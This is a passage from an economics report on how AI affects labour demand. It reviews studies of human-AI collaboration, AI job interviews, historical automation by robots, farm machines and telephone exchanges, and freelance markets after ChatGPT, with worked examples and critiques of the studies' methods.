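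When the overlap is low, a second opinion is very useful. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI that each catch 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. If one flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do, and they rely on different evidence, the chance is 83 per cent. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, in which groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone because the two made different errors. Pooling diagnoses also means that no single doctor has to decide how much weight to give the AI.

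To compare the arrangements, Amin and colleagues measure each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let P be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H that of the person's own information, A that of the AI's, and T the sum of the three. If λ is the overlap, the average squared error is

- 1 / (P + H) for the person alone
- 1 / (P + A) for the AI alone
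- 1 / T + 2λA / T² for a person who sees the AI's answer and double-counts.

The second term in the last line is the penalty for overlap. If P and H are both 1, an AI with a precision of 1 is as well informed as the person, and the best arrangement depends on A as follows.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | A below 1.55 | A above 1.55 |
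| 0.67 | A below 0.68 | A from 0.68 to 1.10 | A above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | A below 1 | Never | A above 1 |

With little overlap, AI helps people from the start and replaces them as it becomes more precise. With a moderate overlap, it first does harm, then helps, then replaces them. For example, at an overlap of 0.67, the person alone has an error of 0.500. Advice from an AI with a precision of 0.5 raises this to 0.507, while advice from one with a precision of 1 lowers it to 0.482. At a precision of 1.3, the person with advice has an error of 0.463, but the AI alone has an error of 0.435. With a high overlap, advising people is never worthwhile, and the task goes straight from people to the machine.

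The AI alone eventually performs best because the person has less and less to add. At an overlap of 0.45 and a precision of 1.55, the AI already has about 70 per cent of what the person knows, but the person still counts all of that shared information twice.

In this model, automation becomes the best arrangement only if people do not learn to use AI better. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would be at least as accurate with the AI's advice as either the person or the AI alone. Automation also requires the AI to keep improving. If the AI never receives much of the relevant information, such as how a patient looks and moves, its precision may level off below the threshold, and having it advise people would remain the best arrangement.

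The model includes only accuracy, though. A firm that also considers wages can have reason to automate some cases even if its staff use AI perfectly. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, with ideal radiologists and a cost of $10,000 for each missed diagnosis, the AI should decide 21 per cent of cases alone, because the radiologist would have reached the same decision.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn to work better with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers covered by Vaccaro and colleagues and finds that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants found out whether their answers had been right. Explanations of the AI's answer were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse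 results when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so they do not prove that feedback caused the improvement.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans in everyday practice as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or simply stopped questioning it. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but the hospitals brought in the software in stages rather than at random, and mortality is a crude measure of how well radiologists read scans.

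### Giving the machine the cases it is sure of

If people use advice badly, a firm can sort the cases instead, as in the example of the easy and messy bank statements. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, work out which cases should go where. Suppose the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at x. A firm that simply follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of such cases that people get right when they see the AI's figure. The machine should decide alone whenever

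max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

As an invented example, suppose an AI gives its judgement of a statement a 95 per cent chance of being right, and people who see that figure judge 88 per cent of such statements correctly. The firm should let the machine decide. If the AI's figure is only 60 per cent and people get 70 per cent right, the firm should ask a person. If the AI's probabilities are unreliable, a firm that has past cases with known answers can use them to correct the probabilities first.

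To measure V(x), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people on an online platform to judge 30 statements each, with a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a link to a web search. They used the results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested those arrangements in a second round. Their plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants in that round. Each participant judged eight statements under each arrangement. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

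The best arrangement left cases to the AI when its prediction was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's probability. Hiding that probability made no detectable difference, so nearly all the gain came from sorting the cases rather than from people and the AI working on the same case. When people had to make every decision, as some laws require, showing them the AI's probability did help, and a three-level signal worked about as well as the exact figure.

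The participants lost accuracy on confident cases mainly because they overrated their own information. The radiologists, by contrast, seemed to underrate the AI's information. The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm.

A similar rule applied to the X-rays gives similar results. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without the AI. The most accurate way of sorting cases makes fewer errors than radiologists reading everything alone, and saves about $4.90 of the $10 that each reading costs in radiologists' time.

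Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also calculated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the most accurate arrangement would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people. But this would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the machine decide everything, so an employer who had to pay the fact-checkers would have little reason to keep them for this task. The participants had no training in fact-checking, however, and professionals might add more.

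### Handing over a whole task

Few trials give a machine a whole task in a working business. The largest here, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), tested interviews for real jobs. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions was filling 48 postings for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). One group of applicants spoke to a human recruiter, one spoke to an AI voice agent, and one chose between the two. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned 67,056 of them to the three groups. The main results compare the 53,660 applicants who had no choice of interviewer.

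Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), a blog post quoting an earlier version of the paper, adds that job starts rose by 18 per cent and the number still in the job after 30 days by 17 per cent. Professional recruiters had forecast the opposite. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI. The people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, though *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that this result is narrower than the others.

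Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to consistency. Human interviewers differ in what they ask and how, so their interviews are hard to compare. The AI kept to a structure while still responding to what each applicant said, and its interviews contained more of the information that recruiters needed. An earlier trial of writing assistants could not have found this because it had no group in which the machine did the task by itself.

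The firm automated interviewing and used AI to augment the selection of staff. No person took part in the AI's interviews, but human recruiters evaluated all of them, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, and that technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of AI interviews. Whether the firm saved any labour therefore depends on how the extra reviewing time compares with the interviewing time saved.

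Firms may also keep a person in the process for reasons other than accuracy. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which applicants whom an AI had rejected had a better opinion of the company if a human manager reviewed the decision.

### Hiring, prices and reorganisation

In these experiments the researchers decided who would use the machine and, in most of them, how many cases there would be. That lets them measure accuracy cleanly, but it leaves out most of what determines labour demand. No radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment could gain or lose a job because of how well the AI did. The experiment also did not measure the price elasticity of demand for X-rays, which partly determines whether a hospital that sorted its cases would buy fewer hours of reading. Agarwal and colleagues add that AI and radiologists can be substitutes on a particular case and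 still complement each other across the whole job. They also leave open whether their results apply to generative AI.

The interview trial led to real jobs, but the 12 per cent rise in offers does not imply an equal rise in employment, because applicants in every group were competing for the same postings. Some of the extra offers may have come at the expense of people interviewed by human recruiters. The trial randomly assigned applicants to interviewers, so it also does not show how many recruiters the firm would employ if it used the AI for everyone.

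A firm that adopts such a system permanently may also reorganise the work around it. In one of the experiments in *Better Together* (2025), the researchers advertised four jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. About a quarter completed it, for a total of roughly 650 hours. Few employers would pay recruiters to do that much interviewing for four vacancies, so much of the AI's work did not replace theirs, but it did give them 1,108 reports to read. The interview also changed who stayed in the running, since applicants who complete one may want the job more than those who do not.

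## Historical records: robots, telephone exchanges and farm machines

Experiments end too soon to show how prices, wages and jobs change after firms adopt a machine. Historical records cover decades, and economists have used them to test several parts of the task model: displacement, the cost limit, and the difference between machines that take over tasks and machines that extend what people can do.

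### Robots in American towns

Industrial robots are about as close as real machines come to those in the task model. Once programmed, they weld, paint or move parts without an operator, so a factory that installs them automates those tasks. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, when American firms added about one robot per thousand workers.

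Robot sales figures cover whole industries rather than towns, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each town's exposure. They multiplied the share of its workers in each industry by the number of robots that industry added per thousand workers, and summed the results. If car factories employ a fifth of a town's workers, and the car industry adds ten robots per thousand workers while other industries add none, the town's exposure is 2. American firms might have bought robots because their industry was already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo based the measure on robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States.

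Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a town's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to towns with no exposure. That is about six fewer jobs per robot. Machinists, assemblers and welders lost the most, but shops and builders also cut jobs, probably because people in the town had less to spend.

Robots make goods cheaper everywhere, so the rest of the country gains something. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a version of the task model to account for this, and estimate a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs for the 120,000 robots added. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it also depends on assumptions about trade between towns.

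The effect on jobs also depends on how much money robots save. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 30 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the $12 machine in the bookkeeping example and 10 per cent for the $27 machine. At a 30 per cent saving, their formula implies that an industry adopting robots loses jobs relative to other industries if the price elasticity of demand is below about 4.5, and they assume it is 1.

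The study's weak point is its reliance on the car industry, which has 38 per cent of all robots. The share of a town's workers who make cars explains two-thirds of the variation in exposure to robots, so any other trouble in that industry could look like an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated exposure in the car industry from exposure in other industries, they found employment effects of −0.46 and −0.37 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Towns that later became exposed to robots were not already doing worse between 1970 and 1990.

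Computers and other equipment had no such effect. Towns whose industries invested more in them did slightly better, if anything, which fits the model's claim that machines reduce labour demand mainly by taking over tasks. Over a longer period ending in 2014, the effect of robots on employment is 40 per cent smaller and their effect on wages 40 per cent larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that lower wages may have brought back some of the jobs.

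### Robots in 17 countries

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which followed 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, reached a more positive conclusion. Firms had a strong reason to buy robots in this period because the price of a robot halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level after adjusting for quality, according to *Robotar som jobbar* (Graetz and Michaels, 2020).

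Industries that buy robots may differ from others in many ways, so *Robots at Work* (Graetz, 2015) measures how suitable each industry was for robots before it bought any. It counts an occupation as replaceable if its title contains something robots do, such as welding, and then calculates the fraction of each industry's hours in 1980 that went to such occupations.

"Robots at Work" (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly a sixth of the total, and lowered output prices in the industries studied. Total employment did not fall significantly, although low-skilled workers' share of it did.

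| Study | What it compares | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 722 American labour markets | Fell | Fell |
| Graetz and Michaels | 14 industries in 17 countries | No significant fall | Rose |
| Bekhtiar and colleagues | Only the industries that use robots, in the same countries | No significant fall | Fell |

The studies disagree partly because they count different jobs. If a car factory lays off welders and they stop eating out, a restaurant may lay off a waiter. Acemoglu and Restrepo count both losses because they look at the whole town, while a study of industries counts only the welders. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Acemoglu and Restrepo also found lower employment in the American industries that adopted more robots.

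The choice of industries also matters. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, point out that Graetz and Michaels's data include sectors with almost no robots, such as education, construction and utilities. These sectors added 0.03 robots per million hours worked on average, against 1.8 in manufacturing and mining. Graetz and Michaels ranked the changes instead of using their size, which gave a lot of weight to tiny differences between the sectors with few robots. The two groups of sectors also differ in ways unrelated to robots.

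When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only manufacturing and mining, and controlled for the age and sex of the workforce, the effect on labour productivity halved, the fall in prices was no longer significant and the effect on wages changed from positive to negative. The wage results then agree with the American ones, but the employment results still do not. The evidence that robots lowered pay in the places and industries that used them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lowered employment outside the United States.

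### Farms that lost their cheap labour

The task model also predicts that firms will automate when labour costs rise, provided a machine already exists. The end of the bracero programme is a good test of this. Under this agreement between the United States and Mexico, Mexican men worked on American farms on seasonal contracts. The United States ended it in 1964, excluding almost half a million workers, in the hope that farms would pay Americans more.

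Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. If farms had kept growing the same crops in the same way, wages should have risen most where the most braceros left. They found that the departures had no detectable effect on the wages or employment of American farm workers. Among the important reasons they give are that farms adopted methods that needed less labour and changed the crops they grew.

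Tomatoes for canning are the best-known case. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had already developed a harvesting machine and a tomato tough enough to be picked by it. California farms picked nearly all of the crop by hand in 1964 and nearly all of it by machine in 1968.

The cost limit explains why wages barely moved. Suppose, for example, that a harvester costs $1.50 for each hour of picking it replaces and farms pay pickers $1.20 an hour, so they pick by hand. When the braceros leave, farms would have to offer $2 to attract enough local workers, but they buy the machine once the wage reaches $1.50. Pickers gain at most 30 cents an hour, and many of them lose the work. If no machine can pick the crop, the technical limit applies, and the farm has to pay more or plant something else.

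A result of "no detectable effect" does not prove that the effect was zero, and state averages may hide farms where pay rose. Still, the study gives unusually clear evidence about the direction of cause. The cost of the alternative rose in 1964 without any sudden improvement in the harvester, and farms switched within a few years.

### The long end of the telephone operator

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took much longer to automate. Almon Strowger patented an automatic exchange in 1891, and one opened in Indiana the following year, but AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

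Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, studied why one company took so long to automate one task. The reason was partly cost. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Connecting calls by hand therefore became harder as a city's network grew, and automatic switching paid off first in large markets. It spread to smaller ones as equipment became cheaper and service areas grew. Models with fixed costs predict this pattern.

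The other part is organisation. Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company had built much of its business around them. They took requests by voice, helped callers who had the wrong number, and recorded calls for billing. Before machines could take over connecting calls, AT&T needed telephones with dials, numbers that a machine could read, new ways to bill, and customers who knew how to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation began only after the company had adapted the machine and the rest of its business to each other.

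This obstacle differs from the reorganisation thresholds in Demirer and colleagues' model, where the firm can rearrange its steps for free once AI is good enough. At AT&T, the rearranging was the expensive part. A firm in that position may have good reason to wait even when the machine is already a much cheaper way to do the task.

In a second paper, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross studied what happened to the workers. Telephone operation was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century, and AT&T automated more than half of its network between 1920 and 1940, city by city. They compared cities before and after the change with cities that had not yet changed, and linked census records to follow individual operators over time.

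Most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were still as likely to have a job as those before them, because secretarial and lower-paid service jobs increased, some of them in new kinds of work. But ten years later, the women who were operators when the machine arrived were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation or to have left the labour force. A study that measured only the employment rate of young women in each city would have missed this loss.

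Bekhtiar and colleagues cite a study of robots in Germany in which the harm fell mainly on young people entering the labour market, rather than on people already in the job. Firms can shrink by dismissing people or by not hiring, and who is harmed depends partly on which they choose.

### Patents and new job titles

Robots, harvesters and telephone exchanges all took over tasks from workers. To compare automation with augmentation, economists need a measure that covers many technologies, and patents provide one.

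Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024), in *New Frontiers*, sorted American patents since 1940 by comparing their texts with descriptions of occupations. They treated a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers in an occupation do, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces. For an accounts clerk, a device that adds columns would resemble the tasks, while a new kind of financial record would resemble the product. They then counted the new job titles in the index that census clerks use to classify people's answers.

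Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles, and demand for their labour rose. Automation patents reduced demand and did not lead to more new titles. Many occupations received both kinds of patent, so overall measures of exposure are poor predictors of whether a job will grow. Autor and colleagues found that the harm from automation has increased since about 1980, while the benefit from augmentation has not.

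The study counts an invention as augmentation if it widens what an occupation can offer, which differs from this report's use of the term. The study does not record whether a person checks the machine's work. It is therefore stronger evidence that new tasks raise labour demand than it is for keeping a clerk to do that checking.

In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) extended the method back to the nineteenth century. No official lists of tasks exist for most of that period, so they had a language model with web search describe what each occupation did in each decade from 1850 to 2010. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if their texts were among the most similar 5 per cent of pairs. The descriptions match official ones from 1940, 1980 and 2010 fairly well, but nobody can check the earlier ones in the same way.

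They calculated the average exposure of each occupation's tasks and the concentration, which is the average squared distance of the tasks' exposures from that average. Suppose a job has four tasks. If each has an exposure of 0.2, the average is 0.2 and the concentration is zero. If one task has an exposure of 0.8 and the other three have none, the average is still 0.2 but the concentration is 0.12. In the second job, the worker can move time from the exposed task to the others, as in the O-ring model.

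| Change of one standard deviation | Employment growth over the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Higher average exposure | 11 to 13 percentage points lower |
| More concentrated exposure | 6 to 7 percentage points higher |
| Faster growth in patents useful to the industry | 8 to 10 percentage points higher |

These signs match the task model. Machines that can do most of a job reduce demand for it, machines that can do only one part do less harm, and productivity gains in an industry raise employment in all its occupations. Inventors may target jobs where labour is scarce, so Schmidt and colleagues predicted patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, and got nearly the same results for the first two effects.

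The result for concentration is weaker than the result for average exposure. It shrinks sharply and becomes less precise with controls for how much of each job was manual or cognitive at the start. Exposure explains only about 2 per cent of the differences in occupations' growth over ten years. Because the method compares occupations within the same decade, it cannot show whether technology raised or lowered total employment.

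New technology affecting manual tasks was associated with falling employment throughout the period. For cognitive tasks, it was associated with rising employment until about the 1960s and falling employment afterwards, as computers took over work that earlier office machines had helped people do. A calculating machine and accounting software may look alike in a patent database but have opposite effects on accountants.

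Like the study of telephone operators, this one found losses among people already in the exposed occupations, with larger losses for older workers. The youngest workers in those occupations gained the most from concentrated exposure, presumably because they found it easier to move to the remaining tasks.

### What should carry over to AI

These results are probably a better guide to the direction of AI's effects than to their size. The estimate of six jobs per robot is for a machine that saves 30 per cent and improves slowly. By the approximation used for the bookkeeping firm, the break-even elasticity is about 3.3 for such a robot and close to 1 for an AI system that costs a few cents a task. AI that works alone may therefore displace more people than robots did and also produce a larger productivity effect. The robot studies cannot show which of these two effects will be greater.

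The price of AI is also falling much faster than the price of robots did. The quality-adjusted price of a robot fell fivefold in 15 years, or about 10 per cent a year. At Roodman and Bye's average rate for AI, a fivefold fall takes under eight months. American towns had 14 years to adjust to robots and had still not recovered by the end of that period.

About two-thirds of what a firm pays for a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, just as most of the cost of a custom AI system is engineers' time. For a firm that subscribes to a general model, the switch may be more like the mechanization of California's tomato harvest, when the machine was already available and farms needed only a reason to buy it.

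That case also suggests a limit on wages. If AI can do a task alone at a known price, workers cannot earn much more than that price for doing it, even if they become scarce. A policy that makes labour more expensive, such as a tighter immigration rule or a higher minimum wage, would then mostly speed up the switch to AI. Where a person must still check the machine's work, wages can rise further because the firm still needs some of the scarce workers.

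Firms adopting language models should see some of the delay that AT&T had in automating its telephone exchanges. AT&T was slow mainly because it had organised itself around operators, and firms today are organised around clerks and analysts. But AT&T also had a near-monopoly, a network of wires and switchboards to replace, and millions of customers to teach. A language model can read the documents and answer the telephone calls that a clerk already handles, so a firm has less to rebuild, and it may lose customers to a rival if it waits. Delays of decades look unlikely in office work, although the historical record is not enough to estimate how long firms will take.

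Later generations of women were protected because girls who had not yet chosen a job could go into secretarial work, which was growing. Of the historical findings, this one depends most on time. People now choose a course of study several years before they start work, and the capability of AI can change greatly in that time, so entrants may suffer the losses that fell on existing workers at AT&T. Schmidt and colleagues project that AI will favour lower-paid and less-educated occupations, reversing the pattern of the past century. They assume that AI will automate cognitive tasks that need little experience, and the projection would change if it took over tasks that need a lot of it.

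None of these records tests the point at which a firm stops checking. When an automatic exchange failed to connect a call, the caller noticed at once and tried again. Robots repeat the same weld, so a factory can measure the error rate before it removes the welder. The threshold 1 − c/(L − M) hardly mattered here, because errors were rare, did little harm or were easy to see. Firms waited mainly for costs to fall or for the rest of the business to be ready. With AI, the error rate varies from case to case and mistakes can look like good work, and a new model may change both within months.

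## Freelance markets: a direct test of a capability threshold

A client on a freelance platform can stop paying for translations as soon as a chatbot translates well enough. Platforms such as Upwork record every job, its price and who did it, so a change in demand appears in the data within months. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 let economists watch what happens to workers as a machine's capability rises.

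Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) argue in *AI and Jobs* that freelancers gain from better AI up to a certain level of capability and lose from further improvements. The final version appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*.

### The inflection point

Let a be the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete. As a rises, a freelancer has less to do by hand, so the cost of a job falls from c to (1 − a)c. But some clients use AI themselves instead of hiring anyone, so the market shrinks. Its size, S(a), is the highest price any client would pay for a job.

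Each freelancer chooses how many jobs to sell, knowing that the price falls by b for every extra job on the market. Economists call this Cournot competition. With n identical freelancers, each sells

q = (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1))

Sales and profit both rise and fall with the margin S(a) − (1 − a)c. A small improvement in AI raises the margin at rate c by cutting costs, and lowers it at the rate at which clients leave. Freelancers therefore gain until

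S′(a) + c = 0

Qiao and colleagues call this the inflection point, although mathematically it is the curve's maximum. Suppose S = 100 − 40a² and c = 40, with nine freelancers and b = 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do (a) | Market S | Cost per job | Margin | Jobs per freelancer | Price | Earnings | Work by hand, in full jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 6 | 46 | 276 | 6 |
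| 0.25 | 97.5 | 30 | 67.5 | 6.75 | 36.75 | 248 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 7 | 27 | 189 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 77.5 | 10 | 67.5 | 6.75 | 16.75 | 113 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

The inflection point is at a = 0.5, where the margin peaks at 70, compared with 60 without AI. Up to that point, each freelancer sells more jobs and makes more profit. But the price of a job, earnings and the hours of human work all fall throughout the table. A freelancer can be in what Qiao and colleagues call the "honeymoon phase" while total labour demand, measured in hours, is already falling.

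The result depends on the shape of S(a). Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster, because early users recommend AI to others and software firms build tools for each occupation. If the clients keenest on AI left at once and the rest held on, the market would lose first and gain later. For example, with S = 60 + 40(1 − a)², which starts and ends at the same values, the margin falls from 60 to 50 at a = 0.5 and then climbs back to 60. The theory therefore predicts that no market goes from losing to gaining as AI improves, a prediction that data can contradict.

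Each client has their own switching threshold, which depends on what a check costs and how much harm an error would do. S(a) reflects how many clients have already crossed theirs, so its inflection point isn't the threshold for any single client. The model keeps the number of freelancers fixed. If two newcomers joined the nine at a = 0.5, each of the eleven would sell 5.8 jobs, fewer than before AI. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, cites evidence that writers began bidding for programming jobs once ChatGPT could help them code, and the 52 Nairobi freelancers Latif surveyed reported growing competition.

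### Translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues collected the work histories of 7,181 translators and 13,230 web developers on an unnamed platform whose list of categories matches Upwork's. They expected ChatGPT to replace the translators and assist the developers. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in each group with the change among construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could do little to help with. They matched affected and unaffected freelancers on experience, prices and ratings, and compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023.

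After ChatGPT's release, translators took 9.0 per cent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 per cent less, relative to the construction designers. Web developers took 6.4 per cent more jobs and earned 66.5 per cent more. The groups had followed similar trends before the release. The translators' losses grew during 2023, perhaps because clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT was good enough.

The number of jobs rose by about 16 per cent for American web developers and 6 per cent for web developers elsewhere, while American translators lost as much as translators elsewhere. This fits the model, because freelancers save time only if they use the tool, and Americans probably had better access to it. When a client stops hiring translators, all translators lose that client, wherever they live.

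The 66.5 per cent rise in web developers' earnings mostly reflects how many of them found any work. In about four months out of five, a freelancer in the data had no job in their main field. Qiao and colleagues measured earnings in logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so they must have added something to each figure, presumably a dollar. On that scale, going from nothing to $600 counts as a rise of 6.4, while going from $600 to $1,200 counts as 0.7. If six more web developers in every hundred found one $600 job each month, the average would rise by about 0.4, which is most of the 0.51 estimate behind the 66.5 per cent. The percentage would also be larger if the same earnings were measured in cents.

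The job counts, by contrast, probably understate the fall. On the same kind of scale, losing one job lowers the figure by at most 0.69, so the translators' average drop of 0.094 means at least one job fewer a month for every seven translators. In the full sample, seven translators together took only about three jobs a month, so the fall in jobs may have been closer to a third.

Building the comparison group a second way reduced the estimated effects on jobs by about 40 per cent and those on earnings by more than half. The direction of the effects stayed the same, but their size is uncertain.

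### Why photographers matter

The study then added eleven more markets. The last column of the table shows whether the further change after March 2023, when OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Market | Jobs per freelancer, whole period | After ChatGPT's release | Further change after GPT-4 | GPT-4 change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
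| Translation | −9.0% | −7.1% | −2.5% | No |
| Business writing | −7.6% | −4.4% | −4.2% | Yes |
| Language tutoring and interpreting | −6.9% | −3.6% | −4.3% | No |
| Information security | +5.7% | +11.2% | −6.2% | No |
| Web development | +6.4% | +6.3% | +0.1% | No |
| Financial planning | +7.7% | +10.5% | −3.1% | No |
| Game development | +9.5% | +7.3% | +2.6% | No |
| Community management | +9.6% | +11.6% | −2.3% | No |
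| Project management | +10.5% | +8.1% | +2.7% | No |
| Contract law | +13.0% | +13.4% | −0.5% | No |
| Data management | +16.5% | +13.2% | +3.7% | No |
| Marketing strategy | +21.0% | +14.0% | +7.7% | Yes |
| Photography | +23.9% | +14.9% | +9.9% | Yes |

Photographers gained more jobs than anyone else, and only marketing strategists gained more in earnings. It is hard to attribute these gains to ChatGPT, which cannot take photographs. It can write proposals and emails, which take freelancers a lot of unpaid time, but construction designers write proposals too, so the time saved should cancel out in the comparison.

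A likelier explanation is that demand for construction design fell for reasons specific to that market, such as a slowdown in building. Every other market would then seem to gain by comparison. The groups' similar paths before November 2022 don't rule this out, because the slump could have come later.

If photography is the better guide to what would have happened without AI, web developers would have lost about 14 per cent of their jobs and translators about 26 per cent. All twelve of the other markets would have lost jobs. These figures are rough, because the researchers matched a different set of people for each market. The ranking of the markets is plausible, with writing and translation at the bottom, and it stays the same whichever market serves as the control. But the theory is about whether AI helps or harms workers in a given market, and that depends entirely on the control.

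### The test with GPT-4

Qiao and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a second rise in capability. In their reading, translation and writing were already past the inflection point in 2022, and web development had not reached it by late 2023. No market went from loss to gain, but information security, financial planning, community management and contract law gained from the first release and lost from the second, which would mean they crossed the inflection point in between.

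The evidence for the four crossings is weak. The researchers estimated GPT-4's effect on three measures in each market, and none of the twelve estimates is significant at the 5 per cent level. None of the markets that lost jobs after the first release later recovered, but this is also weak evidence because there were only three. If the sign of each market's second change were a coin toss, all three would lose jobs again one time in eight.

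ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also released less than four months apart, so clients who did not try ChatGPT until the spring would look the same in these data as clients who responded to GPT-4.

### What other studies of clients and freelancers found

Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied Upwork with a different comparison group and found smaller losses. Their Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports that freelancers who did copy-editing, proofreading and similar work got about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month after ChatGPT's release and earned about 5 per cent less. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had effects of the same size on the freelancers exposed to them. The losses were still growing when the data ended, six to eight months after each release. The comparison group included data-entry freelancers, whose work AI can also do, so the estimates may be too low.

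According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Demirci and colleagues found that clients' postings for automatable writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual jobs. This seems to contradict the gains that Qiao and colleagues found for web developers.

The results may differ partly because the studies count different freelancers. Qiao and colleagues followed only freelancers who had work before November 2022, and established developers can gain even when beginners lose. According to the same summary, Teutloff and colleagues found that in fields that complement AI, such as machine learning, demand rose for experienced freelancers and fell for novices. Qiao and colleagues checked the total number of completed jobs in their eleven extra markets and found that it fell by about 24 per cent in business writing. They could not do this for translation or web development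 because the platform limited how many records they could retrieve.

None of these studies can show what clients did instead of hiring freelancers. A client who stops hiring a translator may be using ChatGPT, or may have hired an agency or cancelled the project. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) has more direct evidence from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Ramp's records show what the same firms paid to freelance platforms and to OpenAI and Anthropic between 2021 and 2025.

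Over that period the freelance platforms' share of the firms' spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the two AI companies' share rose from nothing to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that had used freelance platforms in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The firms that had relied most on freelancers cut their freelance spending most and increased their AI spending most. For each dollar these firms cut from freelance spending, they spent three cents more on AI. A group that had relied on freelancers somewhat less spent 30 cents more on AI for each dollar cut.

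This is the best evidence here that clients replaced freelancers with AI, but it has two problems. Stevens ranked firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in a single quarter, and firms with an unusually high share in one quarter tend to have a lower one later, with or without AI. The top group's share was also significantly higher in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The three cents also exclude the cost of checking. A firm that brings its copywriting in-house pays an employee to write the prompts and check the results, and those wages don't appear on an AI company's invoice. Stevens notes that the data also leave out other in-house costs, such as engineers and servers.

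### Code and translation since 2025

Coding is the natural place to look for a market crossing the inflection point, because AI became far better at it in 2025 and 2026. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork job posts from the first half of 2025 with those from the first half of 2026. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the findings.

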